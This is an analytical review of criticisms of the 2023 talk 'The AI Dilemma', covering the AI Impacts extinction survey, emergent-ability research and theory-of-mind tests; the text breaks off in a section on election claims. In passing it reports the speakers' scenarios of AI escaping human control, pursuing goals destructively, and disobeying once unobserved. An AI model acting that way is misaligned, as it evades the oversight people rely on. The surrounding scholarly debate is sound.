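# Criticisms of "The AI Dilemma", the 2023 talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin

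## What the talk said and who objected

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave "The AI Dilemma", a talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), to an invited audience of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. They argued that a few companies were racing to release powerful AI systems to the public before anyone, including the companies, knew what those systems could do. The video has had millions of views. Journalists and researchers soon objected, some to particular factual claims and others to the way the whole warning was presented.

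Harris and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a non-profit known for campaigning against social media. According to CHT's *The Issues*, Harris was a "design ethicist" at Google in the early 2010s when he wrote a presentation about products that harvest attention. It went viral, and in 2018 he set up CHT with Raskin and a third technologist, Randima Fernando. Raskin, an interface designer, invented the infinite scroll and also works on using AI to decode animal communication. Both men appear in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix docudrama about how social media platforms hold their users' attention and the harm this does. About 38 million households watched it in its first four weeks. The talk's title echoes the film's, and several of the talk's critics thought badly of the film too.

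### Three cities and a video

The talk grew out of phone calls that Harris described in an April 2026 podcast interview (The Singju Post, 2026). He said friends inside the AI labs rang him in January 2023, some weeks after the chatbot ChatGPT came out, to tell him that a large jump in AI's abilities was coming and the race between the companies was out of control. Harris first thought that a thousand people must already be working on AI safety and policy, but he says their papers did not turn into action. He and Raskin interviewed about 100 people in the field and made slides from what they heard. They did not name the insiders who had called, so audiences have only the speakers' word that they relayed the insiders' worries faithfully.

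Harris and Raskin showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington DC and San Francisco, according to CHT's podcast page *The AI Dilemma* (2023). More than a hundred leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business attended the New York showing, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023). Critics who attended that showing saw a slightly different talk from the one later watched online. The New York version opened with a comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, while the recorded one opens with a music video that Raskin made using AI. Raskin said on stage in San Francisco that they had to update the presentation every day.

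The talk was recorded on 9 March 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its more capable model GPT-4 five days later, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known call for a halt to AI development, is dated 22 March. CHT released the talk as a podcast on 24 March and posted the video on 5 April, and on 13 April Harris urged his followers to share it. The Daily Beast places the talk a month after the open letter, which reverses the order for the recorded talk but roughly fits the weeks when the video began to spread.

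The mix-up matters because the letter's signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and the speakers had not asked for that. Harris signed the letter, but on 9 March he had told his audience, "This is not about stopping the research."

By 11 May 2023 the video had passed 1.6 million views on YouTube, according to CHT's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). CHT's *The AI Dilemma*, a later, undated page, gives a total of 3.6 million. The number of people who watched is probably lower than the number of views. Harris and Raskin also gave the talk elsewhere, and CHT lists videos of it from the Summit and Aspen Ideas events in June 2023.

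The video's YouTube page, CHT's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), includes a list of sources. Leaving aside the music and a TikTok clip, the list has eighteen entries: six research preprints, seven press articles, two tweets, a survey page, a forecasting blog and a Wikipedia entry. This is more documentation than most public talks provide, but it is uneven, and some of the talk's most striking numbers have no entry.

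### The argument

Harris and Raskin began by conceding that AI would bring real benefits, such as the Spanish tutor Raskin had just built for himself with ChatGPT in about 15 minutes. They asked whether the companies were releasing the technology responsibly. Within the first five minutes, Harris also told the audience that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. This is a claim about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

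In the transcript that The Singju Post published, the talk's argument starts from three rules about technology. First, a new technology brings a new class of responsibilities. Raskin said nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras reached the market and the jurist Louis Brandeis had to invent one. Second, if the technology confers power, it starts a race. Third, if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because no single player can stop it. The argument depends most on the third rule, because if one careful company could fix the problem by holding back, there would be much less need for the outside intervention that the speakers went on to request.

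Harris and Raskin used social media as evidence for the rules. Harris called it humanity's "first contact" with AI, because apps such as TikTok use a program to predict which post will keep a person scrolling. He said the engineers meant no harm and were only trying to maximise engagement, but the result was addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and "breakdown of democracy". In his account, people noticed these problems but argued about them one at a time, and missed the race for attention that was driving them all. By then news, elections and teenagers' friendships ran through the platforms. Harris called this entanglement and said it made regulation very hard.

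He stated all of this as settled, but neither the talk nor its source list cites a study showing that social media feeds caused the harms he named. This weakens the case about AI, which relies on an analogy with social media.

The "second contact" is with generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, whereas the earlier systems only chose what to show. Raskin called the earlier kind "curation AI" and the newer kind "creation AI". Harris wanted to act before creation AI became as entangled with society as curation AI was.

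Harris and Raskin thought this moment was different from earlier excitement about AI because of the large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns by predicting missing words, usually the next one, in passages from an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right word a little more likely next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. It answers questions the same way, by producing a likely continuation piece by piece.

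Raskin said that in 2017 researchers invented the transformer, a design that turned out to work on much more than words. An image can be treated as a row of small patches and a recording as a string of short sounds, and the program can learn to predict the missing piece of either. He gave brain scans and DNA as further examples. Vision, speech and robotics had been separate disciplines with their own textbooks, and a gain of two or three per cent in one did little for the others. Now, he said, an advance in one of these fields was immediately an advance in all of them. Harris added that progress would speed up because everyone was contributing to a single curve. They named the merged systems "Gollems", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore.

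Transformers did spread across the field, and methods do carry over, but Raskin overstated this when he said that researchers could "just copy paste" their advances. Two of the papers on the talk's source list use diffusion models to reconstruct images from brain activity. These models build a picture by removing noise step by step rather than by predicting the next patch.

Harris and Raskin then described what such systems could already do and might do soon. The dangers they listed included automated hacking, blackmail, scams with cloned voices and propaganda tailored to each reader. They said they had not come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI more capable than people improves itself and escapes control, although Raskin called it "a significant and real concern". But towards the end Harris returned to the extinction figure.

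The last step in the talk's argument was the race among companies to release AI. Harris said Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Microsoft had begun building its chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar a week before the talk, and Snapchat had just added one to its app, which many teenagers use. Raskin tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old about to go away with someone 18 years older, and its replies were encouraging. One staged conversation doesn't show how often a chatbot fails like this, but it shows that the product on sale could. It is also the talk's clearest example of a present harm, which in this report means damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and unsafe advice to children.

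Harris also said that people building AI outnumbered those working on its safety by thirty to one, a ratio with no obvious entry in the source list. In an NBC News interview from the same month, transcribed in the forum post *Video Link*, he told the presenter Lester Holt that the "race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness". Microsoft and Google denied being reckless. Microsoft told NBC that it believed in making AI tools available with guardrails, and Google pointed to its "rigorous testing and ethics reviews".

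### What they asked for

The talk's main request was fairly modest. Harris wanted companies to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models while research continued. He compared the models to drugs and aeroplanes, whose makers must test them before the public uses them. He argued that if even the engineers do not know what a system can do, regulators should presume it unsafe until its makers show otherwise.

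Raskin added two proposals that others had suggested to him and Harris. The first was a "know your customer" rule, a term from banking, which would require a company to establish who was getting access to a new model. The second would make a company liable for damage done by its model if it leaked. His example was Facebook, which had released a language model 13 days earlier to researchers who filled in a perfunctory form. Someone leaked the model online within days.

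Harris and Raskin expected the objection that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Harris answered that unregulated deployment weakens a democracy from within, and that the Chinese government was holding chatbots back because it could not control their output. Raskin argued that Chinese developers follow American work closely and gain most from openly released models, so slower releases would slow them too. Raskin's argument applies mainly to open releases like Facebook's, and much less to chatbots whose makers keep the model on their own servers.

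The speakers also wanted a televised discussion between the heads of the labs, safety experts and civic groups. Beyond that they were tentative, and Harris said near the close, "We don't know what the answers are." They offered no draft law or test that a model would have to pass before release, and they did not say who would enforce the slowdown.

### The critics

Steven Levy of *Wired* attended the New York showing and complained that people cannot think clearly about AI if speakers present it as the apocalypse. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes his remark. Another journalist, Kara Swisher, pressed Harris about the survey behind the extinction figure, and CHT later rebroadcast an interview she did with him as *Feed Drop* (2023). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out how few people the phrase "half of AI researchers" represented, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes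 about technology and the press, examined the survey's raw data for Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Responding to the pause letter rather than the talk, Timnet Gebru and other scholars of AI ethics objected that warnings of future catastrophe draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. The Daily Beast compared the talk to past scares over overpopulation and genetically modified crops. Weiss-Blatt called it "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that accepts and repeats its makers' exaggerated claims about its power.

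Some of the harshest criticisms in circulation are of a *New York Times* opinion piece rather than the talk. Harris and Raskin wrote the piece with the historian Yuval Noah Harari soon after the San Francisco showing, and it reused the extinction figure. The Daily Beast quotes the journalist Charlie Warzel calling the piece "bananas" and the computer scientist Noah Giansiracusa calling it "wildly misleading". Its content overlaps enough with the talk's that their complaints are relevant to the talk too.

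CHT published a reply of sorts, *AI Myths and Misconceptions*, on 11 May 2023, two weeks after Weiss-Blatt's article on the talk. It disputes five reasons people give for not worrying about AI or not slowing it down, including that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, that competition with China rules out a slowdown and that AI is "just a tool". The five do not include the complaint that the talk had misreported a survey or exaggerated what AI could do.

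The dispute has continued since the talk. Harris appears in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary that he says tackles the same problem as "The AI Dilemma". That April, in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) accused the film of giving baseless claims the same standing as expert knowledge.

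## The claim that half of AI researchers fear extinction

Early in the talk, Harris said that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of human extinction "from our inability to control AI", a figure he said had surprised him. He repeated it, then asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half its engineers say there is a 10% chance that "everybody goes down". In The Singju Post's transcript, he ends by asking, "Would you get on that plane?"

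The number comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran between June and August 2022. The organisers took everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and set aside a random half for a different survey. They emailed everyone in the other half whose address they could find. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they contacted about 4,271 people and 738 (17%) responded, some only in part.

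### Three questions

The survey had three questions about how badly AI might turn out, and people who quote it often mix them up.

Harris used the control question, in which AI Impacts asked how likely it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general extinction question had the same ending but was about "future AI advances" of any kind. AI Impacts put each question to a different random subset of respondents.

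Every respondent was supposed to get the outcome question. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

AI Impacts asked all three questions again in 2023 and added a version of the general question limited to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the number of answers for both years.

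| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Gave 10% or more, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control question | 162 | 10% | 50% (81 people) | 661 | 51% |
| General extinction question | 149 | 5% | under half | 1,321 | 47% |
| General question, next 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 41% |
| Outcome question ("extremely bad") | 559 | 5% | 48% | 2,704 | 38% |

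Harris had the arithmetic right, since 81 is half of 162. But the same researchers' answers to the outcome question were more mixed. A quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad result at zero, and on average they gave a 24% chance to an extremely good result and a 14% chance to an extremely bad one.

Steven Levy, whose article in *Wired* was hostile to the talk as a whole, partly confirmed the figure, but he used the outcome question rather than the one Harris had cited. The NBC interview from the same month also used the outcome question. In the transcript in *Video Link*, nearly half of the researchers see at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which fairly describes the result. Lester Holt replied "Leave me at the gate!" when Raskin then made the aeroplane comparison.

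### How many people answered

Several critics first criticized the sample size. Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article, pointed out that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Weiss-Blatt added that some of the 81 were students and that there are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers worldwide.

Mathias Sundin, who writes for the site Warp News, went further in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023). He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and reported "a response rate of 4 percent". The Daily Beast similarly calculated 3%, apparently from the 149 answers to the general extinction question, which Harris had not used.

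Neither number is a response rate, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving each person a random selection of the questions. Most of the 738 never saw the control question, so they cannot have declined to answer it. Because the question was assigned at random, the 162 are a fair sample of the people who were still taking the survey at that point.

A small random sample makes an estimate less precise. With 162 answers and a share near one half, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162), or about 8 percentage points either way. That puts the share between 42% and 58%, so "half" is a reasonable description.

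The 17% is a real response rate, and it is a bigger problem. People who answer a survey may differ in opinion from people who don't, and the margin of error does not account for this non-response bias. If every researcher who ignored the email would have given less than 10%, the share giving 10% or more among all those contacted would be half of 17%, or roughly 9%. If they would all have given 10% or more, it would be roughly 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires information about who replied, which the survey's headline numbers don't provide.

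Some respondents also quit the survey partway through. Grace and colleagues report that 95% of respondents finished in 2023, but only 536 of 738 (73%) finished in 2022. If everyone who quit would have given less than 10%, the talk's 50% figure would fall to about 36%. If they would all have given more, it would rise to about 64%.

The control question does not seem to have driven them away. Only 559 people answered the outcome question, which was meant for everyone, so most of those who left had done so by then. The control question came later, at the end of the survey, in 2023 and probably in 2022 too.

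In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the charge of bias mainly with evidence from 2023. The invitation that year described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have signed up because the survey covered risk. She also looked at respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of worry about extinction. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

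The survey's median of 5% is good evidence for a weaker claim than the one in the talk. It means half of the respondents gave 5% or more, whereas Harris said half gave 10% or more. Grace and colleagues also found a median of 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject, so the share at 10% or above probably depends somewhat on who replies.

However, only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 called the subject a particular interest of theirs, which limits how much they could have affected the result. Even if all of them gave 10% or more on the control question, excluding them would only lower the 51% to about 45%.

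### What Harris left out of the question

Harris shortened the question about controlling AI, which matters more than the sample size. He mentioned only extinction, but the full wording also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could mean a future in which people are alive but have lost any say over what happens to them. Weiss-Blatt complained that "disempowerment" is vague, and Grace concedes part of the point. She writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that simplifying the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind. She adds that AI researchers commonly seem more worried about other things.

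So nobody knows how many of the 81 would have given 10% to the event that Harris described. A 2022 forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite suggests that the narrower wording would have lowered the number. In that study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked specifically about AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting events, said 0.38%. The comparison is rough because Karger's team recruited their experts differently and set a deadline.

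Weiss-Blatt also objected that the question had no time limit. A 10% chance spread over a thousand years is much less alarming than the same chance over twenty. The 2023 survey tested this, and a 100-year limit reduced the share of respondents who gave a chance of 10% or more only from 47% to 41%. Most of the worried respondents were evidently not thinking of the distant future. But the comparison to a plane about to take off suggests a danger much closer than 100 years.

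Sundin complained that Harris and others had picked the higher of two results, a median of 10% rather than 5%. The 10% was for losing control of AI, which can't be more likely than AI catastrophe in general because it is only one of the possible causes. AI Impacts suggests that the difference arose by chance, because different people answered the two questions, or that people found a specific story more likely than a general one.

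The medians also exaggerate the difference between the two sets of answers. People tend to answer in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so when about half of them answer 10% or more, a small shift in opinion can double the median. In 2023, the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more were 51% and 47%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but the medians were again 10% and 5%. Harris used the higher number, but the lower one would not have changed his message much.

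### The aeroplane and the New York Times essay

Sundin thought the aeroplane comparison misleading because in May 2023 nobody had built an AI much smarter than people or had a blueprint for one. He compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. That objection has since weakened. By the autumn of 2023, respondents had already moved their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of beating people at every task from 2060 to 2047.

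The comparison has another fault, which better AI does not fix. Engineers estimating the chance of a crash can use test results and records of earlier crashes, while the survey's respondents were guessing about systems that did not exist. Grace herself says readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The respondents also were not necessarily building the most powerful systems. They had published conference papers, and in 2023 the share working in industry was only 61% as high among those who replied as among those who did not.

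Harari, Harris and Raskin repeated the aeroplane comparison in their *New York Times* essay. They wrote that "over 700" academics and researchers had answered, which Sundin identified as an error. More than 700 people took the survey, but 162 answered this question. The error made the sample look more than four times as large as it was, but did not change the percentage. Weiss-Blatt called for corrections from the newspaper and from *Time*, where the physicist Max Tegmark had made the same claim about half of AI researchers.

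Warzel and Giansiracusa were not the essay's only harsh critics. The Daily Beast quotes the technology writer Jathan Sadowski, who likened its writers to "three idiots" telling scary science-fiction stories by torchlight. The Daily Beast also notes that prominent journalists, including Anne Applebaum and Mehdi Hasan, shared the essay approvingly.

Kara Swisher told Harris that the survey behind the number had no peer review, asked only one question and drew about 150 answers. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." Swisher was right that the survey had not been peer reviewed at the time, and she was close on the number of responses, but the survey had many questions.

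The Daily Beast presents this as hypocrisy, saying that Harris published the essay weeks after giving that answer. He probably published the essay first. Weiss-Blatt was already demanding a correction to it in late April, and when the Center for Humane Technology rebroadcast the interview on 2 June 2023, it said that Harris had sat down with Swisher "recently". Harris's answer is still hard to reconcile with the talk, where by Weiss-Blatt's count this one survey came up three times.

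### Who paid for the survey

Weiss-Blatt also distrusted the survey because of the people behind it. AI Impacts had financial sponsorship from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Its other funders included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged up to $250,000 for the 2022 survey, but AI Impacts says it never received the money because FTX went bankrupt. Weiss-Blatt likened the arrangement to the anti-vaccine activist Robert F. Kennedy Jr. studying vaccine safety.

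Grace replied that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money also goes to respondents, who received $50 each in 2023. The payments are meant to reduce bias by getting more people to reply.

The funders' interests are a good reason to check the wording and the data. AI Impacts published both, and Weiss-Blatt worked from the public dataset. She found few responses and vague questions, but no sign that anyone had altered the results. She also wrote that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. That criticism no longer applies, because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2022 and 2023 surveys together in October 2025.

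### The 2023 survey and later evidence

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted authors from six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The control question produced almost the same result as in 2022, with four times as many respondents. The talk's "half" is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a small sample, but non-response bias could affect both surveys in the same way.

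Three researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They were not discussing the talk, but most of the survey's questions were the same as in 2022.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. This is a fair objection to the outcome question, but the control question, which Harris used, did not include that assumption.

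Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Without a stated mechanism, two people who both answer 10% may have quite different events in mind.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were in fact only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But this seems to have made little difference to the answers, since 59% of these highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and the data cannot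 show how researchers who publish there would have answered.

Grace told the magazine that it was worth having at least one survey on whether researchers take existential risk seriously. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in its FAQ that the results would be out soon.

Some well-known people in the field now give estimates as high as the talk's. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes it. These individual estimates don't show what half of all researchers think.

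Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on another survey and concludes, "Our survey suggests not". Researchers described their worries in their own words, and the themes included misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). One respondent was worried about how people deploy "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence. The two surveys measure different things, however, so a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still write about jobs when asked what is worrying about AI.

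## The claims about what AI could do

Weiss-Blatt also said the talk made AI seem alive and all-powerful. In Techdirt, she objected to the name "Gollem-class AIs", which Harris and Raskin derived from "Generative Large Language Multi-Modal Model". She quoted the phrase "Armies of Gollem AIs pointed at our brains", which does not appear in The Singju Post's transcript and may have come from a slide. She worried that people who picture AI as a creature overestimate what it can do and develop misguided fears.

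Harris had tried to prevent this reading. When he introduced the name, he said he and Raskin were not claiming that the models were "agentic" or had minds and goals of their own. He meant that a language model, like a golem, gains abilities that nobody deliberately put into it. Weiss-Blatt's quotation of this passage starts just after the disclaimer.

However, much of the talk's language undermines the disclaimer. Raskin called a chatbot "this little alien". Harris compared training a model with human feedback to clicker-training a nine-year-old, who will disobey as soon as the trainer leaves the room. Raskin's parable about fishing goes furthest. He said that if you teach an AI to fish, it will teach itself biology, chemistry, oceanography and evolutionary theory, and then "fish all the fish to extinction". Weiss-Blatt's only comment on the parable was "What?" The AI in it pursues a goal,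 and the story is close to the "AGI apocalypse" that the speakers said they had not come to discuss.

By 11 May 2023 the Center for Humane Technology no longer made Harris's distinction. It argued that AI is not "just a tool", because anyone can give GPT-4 a goal and it can make and carry out a plan by itself. This overstated what GPT-4 could do, but it fairly describes the AI agents that companies sell in 2026.

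Weiss-Blatt was right that the imagery contradicted what the speakers said they meant. Whether the imagery also misled people about AI's power depends on what AI could do, and the talk made several checkable claims about that. Harris later said, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that the talk "tried to show that we could predict the future".

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Raskin said that as AI models get bigger, they fail at arithmetic again and again until, "boom", they can do it. His other example was a model that has seen many languages but has learned to answer questions only in English. He said that once it reaches a certain size, it starts answering them in Persian, and that "no one knows why".

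Both examples match earlier results that Wei, Tay and colleagues collected in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Harris also quoted Jeff Dean of Google as saying that there are "few compelling explanations" for such abilities. The line comes from this paper, which Dean wrote with 15 others and which goes on to discuss several partial explanations.

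Raskin seems to have garbled the Persian example. Wei and colleagues described a test in which the prompt contained a couple of worked examples and a question, and the model got no further training. They did not describe models that had learned to answer questions only in English. They also reported that success in Persian required both 62 billion parameters and the training data of PaLM, a Google model, so the data at least partly explained the success.

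Weiss-Blatt made a similar complaint about Bengali. Google had said that one of its programs learned Bengali without training, but the training data included Bengali. That claim was Google's, not the talk's, and Raskin had told his audience that the models had seen many languages.

A more serious challenge came seven weeks after the talk. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. They were responding to Wei and colleagues, not Harris and Raskin.

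Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and the model gets credit only if all five are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. When p is 50%, the model scores only 3% and seems unable to add. When p rises to 80%, the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. The score seems to jump suddenly even though the model's accuracy on each digit has improved steadily.

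Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concluded that if human-level general AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

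His later work makes that look optimistic. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions on one science test, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, closely tracked the computing power used to train it. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other options listed, because the probabilities of the wrong options also change in ways that are hard to predict. A smoother scoring method did not solve the problem.

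*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a paper from the same year, similarly objects that a smooth curve may be measuring the wrong thing, because a model can give more probability to correct answers without getting any better at telling them from incorrect ones. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), changing the scoring method does not remove the jumps on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic.

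Some jumps also seem to be real changes inside the model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, varying only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. Bigger models succeeded more often. The size at which an ability first appears therefore depends partly on luck.

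Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw something similar during training. The probability their models assigned to the correct next word stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a different point in each run. The jump came when the model learned which earlier words to draw on. When the researchers copied that attention pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability. Their language models had at most 410 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so the largest models may behave differently.

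Raskin overstated the arithmetic example, since much of the jump came from how the answers were scored, and he got details of the Persian example wrong. But he was right on the broader point that nobody in 2023 could predict when a model would gain a particular ability, and researchers have only partly solved that problem since.

### A nine-year-old's theory of mind

Raskin then said that AI was developing theory of mind, the ability to model what someone else is thinking. He said GPT had none in 2018, reached the "strategy level" of a four-year-old in 2020 and a seven-year-old by January 2022, and was almost at the level of a nine-year-old that November. Harris found it "really creepy" that researchers had noticed this only a month before the talk.

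The ages come from the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who gave language models written versions of the false-belief tasks that psychologists use with children. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. The model passes if it predicts that Sam will think the bag contains chocolate. Kosinski concluded that the best model, GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-olds.

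In February 2023, the month before the talk, Ullman made small changes to Kosinski's stories and got very different results (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as what Sam believed was inside. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. A stray double space in one prompt changed the model's answer about what Sam loves eating.

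Kosinski had argued that either the models have theory of mind or psychologists should rethink the tests they use on people. Ullman rejected that choice, arguing that psychologists can trust a test for children without trusting it for programs, because we have reason to think the two arrive at their answers differently. He also thought that a few telling failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine correctly answers 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

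Ullman was criticising Kosinski, not the talk, but his results were public at the time and apply directly to what Raskin said. Raskin also added his own exaggeration by calling the result a nine-year-old's "strategy level". Predicting what Sam believes is not strategy, so a model can pass such tests as often as a nine-year-old without showing that it can strategise like one.

Kosinski later used a harder test. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4, a better model than any in the talk, solved about as many as six-year-olds do, which is three years below the level the talk had claimed for a weaker model.

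Later models did show the strategic ability that Raskin described, though. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play two games against computer opponents. One was a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of varying sophistication. The simplest did not reason about the player's thinking, while the most sophisticated anticipated how the player would try to outguess it. GPT-5 adjusted to each kind of opponent and did better than the adult participants. In the other game, where a worker decides whether to shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 did about as well as people. Most of the older models did worse.

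A model can't win these games by recalling a familiar plot, as it could with the false-belief stories. The games don't show whether GPT-5 represents other minds the way people do, but that hardly matters for the talk's purposes, because a system that reliably outguesses people is a concern either way. The claim was overstated in March 2023, but by the time of GPT-5 it was too modest, at least for games like these.

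### Research-grade chemistry

Harris said that the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that ChatGPT was better at it than many AIs that researchers had trained specifically for chemistry. He also said that anyone who wanted to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies could now find out how, because "we just shipped that ability to over 100 million people". He named no study on stage, and Weiss-Blatt's article does not discuss the claim.

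"Silently taught themselves" is a misleading way to describe training, because a language model learns chemistry from the text about chemistry in its training data. Harris was right that a developer can release a model without knowing everything it has learned.

The weapons claim has a bigger problem, because someone can know about chemistry without being able to do it. A written answer can be wrong or incomplete, and a beginner may not notice. Practical work also requires skills and equipment that a chatbot can't supply.

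The best test of this gap is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Those models were about two years newer than the ChatGPT Harris was talking about, so it is very unlikely that the 2023 version had given 100 million people a working ability to make weapons.

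Hong and colleagues were not responding to the talk, and their result does not rule out a smaller effect or show how much AI would help someone with training. It is also only weak evidence about later models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated that model as having reached its lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. Harris was worried about a real danger, but the evidence indicates that it had not yet happened when he said it had.

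### The last human election

Raskin said that "2024 will be the last human election." He meant that human candidates would become figureheads and the side with more computing power would win, though he did not rule out an AI running for president in 2028. AI would write the campaign messages and test them on the whole population, and bots would spend years building relationships with voters to persuade them.

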